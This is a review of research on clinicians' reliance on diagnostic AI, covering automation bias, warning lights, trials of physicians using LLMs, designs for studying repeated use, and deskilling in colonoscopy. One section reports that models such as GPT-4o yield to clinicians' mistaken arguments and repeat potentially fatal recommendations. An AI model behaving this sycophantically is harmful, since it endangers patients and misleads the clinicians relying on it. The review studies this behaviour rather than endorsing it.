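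When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning. With a single diagnosis and a brief explanation, they did so 25.0% of the time if the explanation was correct and 30.6% if it was not. With a list of five diagnoses, they matched a wrong first choice 63.3% to 80.0% of the time. The researchers suggest that seeing the reasoning helped physicians override errors, but these results support that only in comparison with the list.

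That result is surprising, since a list of alternatives should encourage doubt. The researchers suggest that people who see five named options think the list is complete and stop considering others. The list's wrong diagnoses may also have been more believable, because each prompt produced its own errors on its own set of cases. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases* cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which people trusted longer AI answers more, but length alone cannot explain this result, because the list and the step-by-step reasoning were both about 200 words long.

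The written explanations in the two studies also differed. In Xu's study, one model made a diagnosis from a photograph and another explained it. In Spitzer's, the same model did both, and its explanations referred to symptoms and history that a radiologist could compare with the case description, though the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Spitzer's participants were also specialists working in their own field, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, while Xu's physicians were generalists on a task that most of them failed.

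### A traffic light on the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning on 72 physicians with training in AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. The warning, shown to half of the physicians, gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

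This average covers both sound and flawed recommendations. If the warnings made no difference on the three sound cases, they raised scores on the three flawed ones by about 15 points. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

Three LLMs from different companies produced the ratings. The trial's public registration, filed by Lahore University of Management Sciences, lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so under this plan only two of the three rated another model's advice. The light would be red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three models were 100% confident, and orange otherwise.

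Suppose each of the three models would wrongly give full marks to one error in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would approve fewer than 1 error in 100 (0.2³ = 0.8%). If they all missed the same errors, they would approve 20 in 100, and the physician would see a green light for each one. That could be worse than showing no light, because the green light might lead a physician who had doubts to drop them.

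LLMs learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which tested an AI grader of answers to patients' questions, lists correlated errors and models' tendency to favour their own output among the risks of having one AI evaluate another. The trial mostly avoided these risks because people had planted the errors. A model may easily spot a mistake that somebody inserted into its advice but rate its own mistakes highly, since whatever led it to make them could also lead it to approve them. A trial using errors that ChatGPT had made itself would be a harder test of the light.

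False warnings would also be more common in practice. Suppose a light turns red for 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Nine in ten red lights would mark a wrong answer if half of the answers were wrong, as in the trial, but only about one in three would if 5% were wrong.

### Accuracy on similar cases

In an experiment with 272 people, seeing how accurate the AI had been on similar past cases helped, but seeing its overall accuracy did not. If the same is true of physicians, the coloured light in Qazi's trial probably helped more than the overall accuracy figure shown with it.

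An invented example shows why similar cases could matter. Suppose an AI reads 900 common cases with 96% accuracy and 100 unusual ones with 60% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 92.4%, which greatly overstates how reliable it is on an unusual case. It makes 36 errors on the common cases and 40 on the unusual ones. A clinician who knew both accuracy figures could double-check only the unusual cases, which make up a tenth of the total but contain more than half of the errors.

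Such figures require enough past cases with known outcomes. If the AI was right on 12 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy on such cases could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The system also has to match cases on medically relevant features, because software can rate two moles as similar even when they have different causes.

### Does cheaper checking help?

A clinician may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If effort were the main obstacle, explanations that lay out the evidence should help people reject errors.

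In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as colleagues who saw a single diagnosis, even though the reasoning gave them more to check against the case. Skitka's students followed most wrong instructions even though they could have checked them at a glance. With CORA, physicians were more likely to accept a wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it.

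An easy check is useful only if it can reveal an error in the advice. Suppose 90% of melanomas and 60% of unusual harmless moles have uneven borders. A lay person who reads "the border is uneven" can quickly confirm it, but an uneven border multiplies the odds of melanoma by only 1.5. The same explanation is less likely to mislead a dermatologist who knows how common uneven borders are. A recommendation that cites a potassium result is easier to test, because a doctor can look up the result and see whether the cited value is wrong.

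None of these experiments varied how much effort it took to check the advice while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this by giving all clinicians the same wrong recommendation and a laboratory result that contradicts it, then showing half of them the result on the screen and putting it several clicks away for the rest.

Clinicians may also check the AI's advice mainly when they already disagree with it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* found that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) by 2.8 points over AI without explanations. Their eye movements showed more mental effort when they disagreed with the AI. If the AI's wrong answer matches the clinician's first impression, no disagreement prompts that effort, and an explanation may only make the wrong answer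 look right. A warning from an independent source could still make the clinician look again.

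## Does a clinician with AI do better than either alone?

A hospital that buys diagnostic AI may hope that clinicians will do better with the AI than without it, and that the two together will do better than either alone. But clinicians can improve with the AI's help and still do no better than the AI would alone.

Suppose a doctor and an AI separately diagnose the same 100 patients:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
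| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor right | 63 | 7 |
| Doctor wrong | 22 | 8 |

Working alone, the doctor gets 70 cases right and the AI gets 85. The doctor then sees the AI's answers. The doctor switches to the AI's answer in 11 of the 22 cases where only the AI was right, and keeps the right answer in 5 of the 7 where only the doctor was right. Including the 63 cases both got right, the doctor finishes with 63 + 11 + 5 = 79 right answers, which is 9 more than before but 6 fewer than the AI alone.

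Counting from the AI's score shows what it would take to beat the AI:

right answers with AI = AI's right answers + AI errors the clinician fixes − right AI answers the clinician rejects

In this example that is 85 + 5 − 11, or 79. A better AI leaves fewer errors to fix, so the clinician can reject fewer right answers before doing worse than the AI alone. The physicians who used CORA in Chanda's study fixed 31 of its errors but rejected 67 of its right answers, so they got fewer right than CORA alone.

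*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments across many fields, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most trials of LLMs. For medicine, *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with LLMs outperformed clinicians alone on average, though the effects varied widely and the risk of publication bias was substantial. These results support the hope that clinicians do better with AI than without it, but leave open whether they also do better than AI alone.

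### Four trials of physicians with LLMs

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 50 physicians, is the usual example of AI failing to help. GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores, although it did much better alone. Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had used the tool, so the result can't be explained by physicians ignoring it. But the comparison with GPT-4 alone was not quite fair, because the research team refined a prompt for the model while the physicians had to write their own. The model's score also comes from only three runs through six cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead over unaided physicians is 2 to 30 points.

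Goh's group also tested patient management, or choosing tests and treatments. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through five written cases that revealed information in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The GPT-4 group also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it.

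Some of that gain may reflect thoroughness. The graders gave credit for good suggestions without subtracting points for bad ones, and longer answers scored higher. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reported a much larger gain. Qazi's group tested GPT-4o with 60 physicians in Pakistan who had completed training in LLMs. Among the 58 who finished, scores were 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% with conventional resources only, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

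*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5, and difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could list three diagnoses per case. The right diagnosis appeared on 37.2% of lists from participants without AI, 57.5% from those with it, and 77.1% from GPT-5 alone.

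The AI group in this trial answered each case before seeing the AI's suggestion, and 25.4% of those first answers were right, compared with 37.2% of the control group's answers. Participants may have tried less hard because they knew they would see a suggestion. Without a control group, the trial would have shown a gain of 32 points instead of 20.

Dividing each gain by the distance between unaided physicians and the AI gives the share of the gap that physicians closed:

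| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management, Goh's group | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Diagnosis, trained physicians in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | 71% |
| Kidney disease, Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

In all four trials, physicians with AI scored higher than physicians without it, though the difference in the first trial could be due to chance. Physicians with AI did not outscore the AI alone in any of the trials. The 91% figure is very uncertain because the gap in its denominator was small and could itself be due to chance.

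### Training and model strength

Goh's group got very different results in its two trials, although both used GPT-4, began within a day of each other and gave physicians little training. Neither the model nor the training can therefore explain the difference. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, suggests that the task, the scoring or the way physicians used the model may explain it.

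The trial in Pakistan cannot show whether training contributed to the large gain from AI, because both groups were trained. The physicians had 20 hours of training, including how to recognize when the AI is wrong, according to LUMS, the Lahore university that led the trial. The trial therefore measures the effect of access to GPT-4o on trained physicians. Much of the gain comes from their low starting point. Even with AI, they scored slightly below Goh's unaided American physicians, though the graders and possibly the cases differed. The share of the gap they closed is better evidence that training helped than the size of the gain, but it compares different countries and models. A factorial trial that randomly assigned both training and access would separate the two effects.

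A stronger model gives physicians more correct suggestions, but they don't always accept them. In the kidney trial, there were 178 cases in which participants were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected their answer in 85 of these, a RAIR of 48%. Poor prompting cannot explain the other 93, because everyone saw the same prepared suggestion for each case. Participants could also give three diagnoses, so they could usually accept the suggestion without dropping the one they favoured. Among the explanations that Goh and colleagues offered for their own result but did not test, these findings favour the idea that physicians dismiss correct suggestions.

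Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only 1 of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. The published percentages imply that the 69 are all the cases participants first got right, including those where GPT-5 agreed with them. The share of right answers lost when GPT-5 was wrong must therefore be higher than 1 in 69, so the figure is a poor measure of RSR.

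### AI as a first or second opinion

If giving clinicians access to AI is not enough, a better way of working with it might help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for comparing its reasoning with a physician's. They used the same six cases and scoring as Goh's diagnostic trial, with a new group of 70 physicians.

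Physicians in the first-opinion group pasted the case into the AI and read its analysis before writing their own. Those in the second-opinion group answered first, using conventional resources, then pasted in the case together with their answers. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. It then produced a table of the candidate diagnoses, showing whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each one and the evidence for and against it. Physicians could question the AI further before submitting a final answer.

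The average score was 85% with AI as a first opinion and 82% with AI as a second opinion, compared with 75% for conventional resources. Both gains were statistically significant. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, consistent with Xu's finding that order hardly affected final accuracy, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most directly affect care, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

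The 75% baseline came from the second-opinion group's own first answers, which raises the same worry about effort as in the kidney trial. The problem looks minor here because Goh's control group scored almost the same on the same cases.

Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the collaborative design, since GPT-4 alone did about as well as it had in Goh's trial. That is plausible, but their trial had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot. Their physicians were also more used to generative AI, with about 39% using it every week, compared with 16% in Goh's trial.

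The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median close to 90%. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI alone and physicians using it, but this does not show that they were equal. The AI's score is based on 30 responses, and the scoring method may have lowered it, because the system listed seven next steps without ranking them and graders counted only the first three. Physicians could pick the best from all seven.

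An average also hides differences between cases. With AI as a second opinion, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Most of the overall benefit came from a drop in very poor answers, which may matter more to patients than a slight improvement in the typical answer.

### When the clinician steers the AI

The AI's second opinion was less independent than the instructions required. Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's own list of diagnoses included all three that a physician had proposed. It did in 48% of the 29 cases where the AI had seen the physician's answers, and in 3% of the 29 where it had not.

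Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, examined this influence in simulations with 61 published hospital cases. They tested 21 versions of eight models, none newer than 2025, and ran each case 20 times. Each model analysed the case first alone and then with notes attributed to a clinician, and was told both times to reach its own view. Expert notes included the right diagnosis, while misleading notes left it out and recommended next steps that could delay care or harm the patient.

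The AI's list included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average with expert notes, and 5.4 points less often with misleading notes. The drop with misleading notes ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Over 20 runs, GPT-4o also repeated, at least once, 78% of the recommendations that expert raters had judged potentially fatal.

The average gain is larger than the average loss, but the two should not be compared by size alone. A clinician who has already written down the right diagnosis gets little from an AI that repeats it, and Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the AI was repeating the diagnosis or reasoning better. The loss falls on clinicians who have missed the diagnosis and most need another view. If a clinician missed the diagnosis in 30 cases, a drop of 29.8 percentage points would mean the AI offered the right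 answer in about 9 fewer of them.

Lopez and colleagues also had simulated clinicians argue with the models. They measured how often a model that was wrong accepted a right diagnosis, and how often a model that was right gave in to a plausible wrong one. This amounts to measuring RAIR and RSR with the clinician as the adviser and the AI as the one who decides:

| Model | Gave in to a right argument | Gave in to a wrong argument | Ratio |
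| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 26% | 6% | about 4 |

The ratio shows how much reassurance a doctor can take when the AI first disagrees and then switches to the doctor's answer. If one of the two original answers was right, the switch multiplies the odds that it was the doctor's by this ratio. With GPT-4o, the odds barely change. Extended reasoning, in which the model does more computation before it answers, made GPT-5's agreement more informative, but it also made GPT-5 reject about three quarters of valid corrections.

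Simple changes to the instructions helped. When the researchers added a statement that the clinician was unsure, GPT-5 regained the accuracy it had lost to misleading notes and still benefited from expert ones. But a confident, mistaken doctor is unlikely to add that statement, so the software would have to.

Everett's system gave the AI the physician's answers and asked it to ignore them temporarily. A more direct remedy would be for the software to withhold those answers until the AI had recorded its own analysis, and to hide that analysis until the physician had answered. Each would then give an independent opinion, and the AI could still critique the physician's reasoning afterwards. The physician would still have to give a first answer without help, which may be a disadvantage if seeing the AI's analysis first does improve decisions about next steps.

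### Who should have the last word?

If an AI scores higher alone than with a physician, the physician's final say lowers the score, which is the case for letting AI decide some questions. Goh's group found physicians with GPT-4 no better than GPT-4 alone at patient management, and sees potential for standalone use in certain situations. In the kidney trial, specialists rejected or overlooked a right answer from the AI 93 times. A patient harmed by one of those decisions would be no better off because a human had made it.

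Goh and colleagues nevertheless warned against reading their diagnostic trial as support for AI without physician oversight. Clinicians had already selected and summarized the facts in the trial's cases, whereas a physician usually has to gather them by interviewing and examining the patient and deciding which tests to order. Everett and colleagues add that LLMs may have an advantage on written cases because they learn from similar texts.

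Newer studies weaken this objection but don't remove it. OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*, a company blog post, describes an April 2026 study in *Science* in which an LLM outperformed physicians on tasks that included emergency triage from unedited patient data. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's system, which works towards a diagnosis step by step, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Generalists would normally refer many such cases to a specialist, so outperforming them is weak evidence about who should have the final say.

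Treatment decisions are harder to score than diagnoses. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. Goh's management trial does not support this on written cases, but the trial report explains why such cases may be a poor test. Two patients with the same 2 cm lump in the lung can need different plans. One who is unlikely to return may need a biopsy immediately, while one with a short life expectancy may be better off with repeat scans. The right choice depends on facts and preferences that a case summary may not contain.

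Physicians outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases in the Pakistani trial. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. This is a reason to keep a physician involved, but the researchers identified the cases only after grading. For the physician's involvement to help, the physician has to recognize such cases in advance and accept the AI's answer in most of the others.

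The disagreement therefore depends largely on what the clinician knows that the AI does not. In the example of 100 patients, giving the doctor the final say results in six fewer right answers. It would still be worthwhile if information from outside the record let the doctor fix more than six additional AI errors. Studies that use written cases can't measure that number, because the doctor and the AI read the same text. A trial with real patients could, if it compared clinicians with and without AI, as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* did in Kenya, and also recorded what the AI would have decided alone.

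## How can a study detect behaviour that changes with repeated use?

Many of the experiments described so far last an hour or two, and each clinician sees AI advice on a few dozen cases, but a hospital may use the same tool for years. If clinicians respond to its advice differently on the hundredth case than on the first, the results of a short experiment will not reflect how they respond after long use.

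With experience, clinicians may come to trust a tool that is usually right and stop checking it, which makes its errors more dangerous. They may also learn where it fails, for example on scans from one old machine, and make its errors less dangerous by checking those cases more carefully.

Clinicians can also develop alert fatigue, a tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that were false or unhelpful. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, cite evidence that even a small number of bad sepsis predictions can cause it. A tool can therefore lose its value to clinicians even if its accuracy stays the same.

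A clinician who leaves part of a job to a tool gets less practice at that part and may do it worse during an outage or at a hospital without the tool.

### How aided cases affect unaided ones

A convenient way to test an AI tool is to randomize case by case, showing its advice for half of a clinician's patients and hiding it for the rest. Each clinician then serves as their own comparison, as in a crossover experiment. But this works only if advice about one patient does not affect decisions about the next, an assumption statisticians call non-interference.

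Using a tool can change how clinicians work on later cases without it. A doctor used to seeing boxes around suspicious spots may search less carefully without them, which lowers the unaided results and makes the tool look better than it is. If the boxes have taught the doctor what to look for, the doctor may search unaided cases better than before, which makes the tool look worse than it is. Either way, the unaided cases no longer show how the doctor would work if they had never used the tool.

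The aided cases are also unrepresentative, because the doctor has had advice on only half of the earlier patients. Raji and Liu modelled this problem using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a computer's risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. In one of their models, people follow advice more often when more of their cases come with it. In another, people can act on a limited number of warnings, so they follow a smaller share as warnings become more frequent.

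These habits can distort a trial's results, as a made-up example shows. Suppose doctors would gain 10 points of accuracy by following the AI every time they disagreed with it. In a trial that gives advice on half the cases, they follow it in 50% of disagreements, so the trial finds a gain of 5 points. If getting advice on every case made them follow it 70% of the time, the gain after a full rollout would be 7 points. If the extra warnings tired them and they followed it only 30% of the time, the gain would be 3 points.

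Raji and Liu also ran simulations with the Wisconsin data. When one simulated judge saw scores for every case and another saw none, instead of each seeing scores for half their cases, the estimated effect changed by up to ten times for one group of defendants. The judges' reactions came from the model, so the simulations show only how large the error could be. The Wisconsin team had tested for carry-over between cases and found none. But their test varied the order of the cases and kept the share of cases with scores the same, so it could not detect a habit that depends on that share.

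### Four effects instead of one

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose four estimands for trials of repeated use. An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, such as the effect of the hundredth use of a tool compared with no use. Each of the four compares results on the same case after different histories with the tool. In this invented example, the case is a doctor's hundredth:

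| History | AI on cases 1–99 | AI on case 100 | Right on case 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never used | No | No | 84% |
| First use | No | Yes | 88% |
| Always used | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Just removed | Yes | No | 78% |

The four effects, with Wang and Baiocchi's symbols, are:

- The *global effect* (τ) is always used minus never used: 80 − 84 = −4 points.
- The *immediate effect* (δ) is first use minus never used: 88 − 84 = +4 points.
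- The *habituation effect* (Δ) is always used minus first use: 80 − 88 = −8 points.
- The *skilling effect* (λ) is just removed minus never used: 78 − 84 = −6 points.

The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because the first-use result cancels out:

τ = δ + Δ = (88 − 84) + (80 − 88) = −4

Growing over-reliance could turn the initial gain into a loss. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of cases. New users are right on 95% of cases when the AI is right and 60% when it is wrong, so their overall accuracy is 88% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60). After 99 aided cases, they are still right on 95% of cases when the AI is right, but on only 20% when it is wrong, and their overall accuracy falls to 80%.

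A trial that reported one average over all 100 cases could miss a change in behaviour with repeated use. If the global effect fell steadily from +4 on the first case to −4 on the last, the average would be zero, and the tool would seem to make no difference.

Comparing experienced users with and without the tool would be even more misleading. They are right 80% of the time with it and 78% just after losing it, so it appears to help by 2 points. Those 2 points are the global effect minus the skilling effect, −4 − (−6), so the apparent benefit only offsets part of the skill loss that the tool caused.

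The appropriate remedy may depend on whether each effect is positive or negative. If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, clinicians need practice before they use the tool on patients. If the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect is negative, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular refresher training, or showing advice only on cases where it is likely to help.

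The effects do not show why behaviour changed, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews. Separating cases by whether the advice was right would also help, because over-reliance lowers accuracy when the advice is wrong and alert fatigue lowers it when the advice is right. Clinicians who merely ignore a tool should do about as well as they would without it, so a negative global effect suggests over-reliance or lost skill.

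### The stepped double wedge

Nobody can see a doctor's hundredth case after four different histories, so a trial has to compare groups of doctors. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", which randomly assigns each clinician to a schedule. Medical researchers already run stepped wedge trials, in which groups start using something new at different times. The double wedge adds groups that stop. With four steps, it has eight arms:

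| Arm | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always on | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Always off | – | – | – | – |
| Start at 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start at 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start at 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Stop at 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Stop at 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop at 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

At step 3, clinicians in the "always on" and "stop at 4" arms have had AI on every case so far, while those in the "always off" and "start at 4" arms have never had it. The difference between the two groups estimates the global effect.

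Clinicians in the "start at 3" arm are using AI for the first time. Comparing them with the never-users gives the immediate effect, and comparing the constant users with these first-time users gives the habituation effect. Clinicians in the "stop at 3" arm have just lost the tool, and comparing them with the never-users gives the skilling effect. All three comparisons are made at the same step, so a change that affects everyone, such as sicker patients in winter, is not mistaken for habituation.

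This design estimates the global effect less precisely than an ordinary two-group trial. By step 4, only the "always on" and "always off" arms can contribute to the estimate. If 80 clinicians are divided equally among the eight arms, those two arms contain only 20 of them, whereas a two-group trial would use all 80. The confidence interval is therefore about twice as wide. Wang and Baiocchi derive unequal arm sizes that limit the worst-case error across all four effects, but these recover only some of the lost precision.

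Longer trials also need more arms, two for every step. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review of earlier research had 89 participants who made 28 decisions each. If every decision were a step, the trial would need 56 arms, with fewer than two people in each on average. Researchers could treat each block of cases as a step instead, but they would then measure the immediate effect over a whole block, and habits could form before the block ended.

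For a small trial that needs only the global effect, case-by-case randomization may still be the better choice, despite its bias. Wang and Baiocchi simulated clinicians who agreed with the AI more often the longer they used it. The double wedge had a smaller overall error than case-by-case randomization only with more than about 175 clinicians when this tendency was strong, and more than about 3,700 when it was weak. But case-by-case randomization cannot separate the other three effects without further assumptions.

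The double wedge has assumptions of its own:

- A clinician's decisions depend only on that clinician's history with the tool, and not on what colleagues have seen.
- The tool affects patients only through the clinician's decisions.
- Clinicians do not change their behaviour in advance because they expect the AI to start or stop.
- The algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and gives a single discrete recommendation, such as "biopsy".

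The first assumption fails if doctors discuss the tool with each other or compete for the same intensive care beds. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomizing whole sites in such cases. LLM chatbots violate the last assumption because their free-text answers depend on the user's question and can adapt to the user over time. If the chatbot and the clinician both change, it is hard to tell which caused a change in accuracy.

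Few researchers have looked for any of these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published from 2023 to mid-2026, including 149 in medicine. In every trial, some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with use or persisted after the algorithm was removed. An AI research tool screened the papers and extracted the data, which one person then checked. That person changed 36 of the tool's entries on this question, so the percentage is approximate.

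### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. This loss is called deskilling, and the best-known evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves. The main measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

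Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The team compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before with those from AI-free days in the three months after:

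| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

These results resemble the invented example. Within the second period, AI seems to raise detection by 2.9 points, but detection with AI is 3.1 points lower than in the period before AI. Either difference could be due to chance.

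Budzyń and colleagues argue that unaided control groups in other colonoscopy trials may also have done worse than normal, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, detection was 40.4% without AI and 54.8% with it. Nobody has shown that using AI lowered unaided detection in that trial too, but if it had done so by 6 points, the gain over ordinary practice would be about 8 points instead of 14.

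The Polish study had no clinics that went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots with patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that the heavier workload may have lowered detection. The team had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing. Patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas to find.

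The drop was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though this difference could be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest fall, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a decline.

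Even if AI did cause the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. They were still using AI on other days and may have paid less attention without it. In a letter responding to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that when a tool reliably takes over one task, clinicians shift their effort to others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. If that had helped these endoscopists find adenomas, their detection rate with AI should have been higher than before, but it was not. In its reply, the Polish team describes the study as a way to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

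### Later studies

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced ones, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly from before to after.

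These results make a large, lasting loss of skill less likely, but a moderate one is still possible. The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The figure in Poland was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the two intervals overlap. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so it could miss a decline in finding them.

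Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones still used it on other days. The loss may therefore fade once endoscopists stop using AI. But the Norwegian study also lacked a group that never used AI. Its less experienced endoscopists gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

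The same problem affects a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline and the best performers kept improving. A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different worry, that AI distracts endoscopists from serious lesions. The endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. If cancer was equally common in both groups of patients, endoscopists using AI must have missed over half of the cancers they would have found without it. Differences between the patients seem a more likely explanation.

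Trainees face a different risk, because they may never learn a skill that AI performs for them. But *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better on quality measures, though the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists. In a randomized trial of 52 software engineers, described in Scientific American, those who completed a coding task with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five trials, identifies the priority question for research as how training with AI affects later unaided work.

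### Testing skill loss with staggered stops

A stepped double wedge could test for skill loss without comparing different periods. Some endoscopists would never use the AI, while others would use it for several months and then stop on randomly chosen dates. Researchers would compare each group that had just stopped with the never-users over the same weeks. Both groups would gain experience during the trial, and both would be affected if a screening programme closed and the clinics became busier.

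The first colonoscopies after endoscopists stopped using AI would resemble those on the AI-free days in Poland. The endoscopists would then continue without AI, as in Norway, so researchers could check whether detection recovered in later colonoscopies. This would help distinguish a brief lapse in attention from a lasting loss of ability.

Such a trial would need to be much larger than the Polish study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group, even if every result were independent. If they counted only the first case after each stop, as Wang and Baiocchi's definition of the skilling effect requires, they would need about 820 endoscopists in each group.

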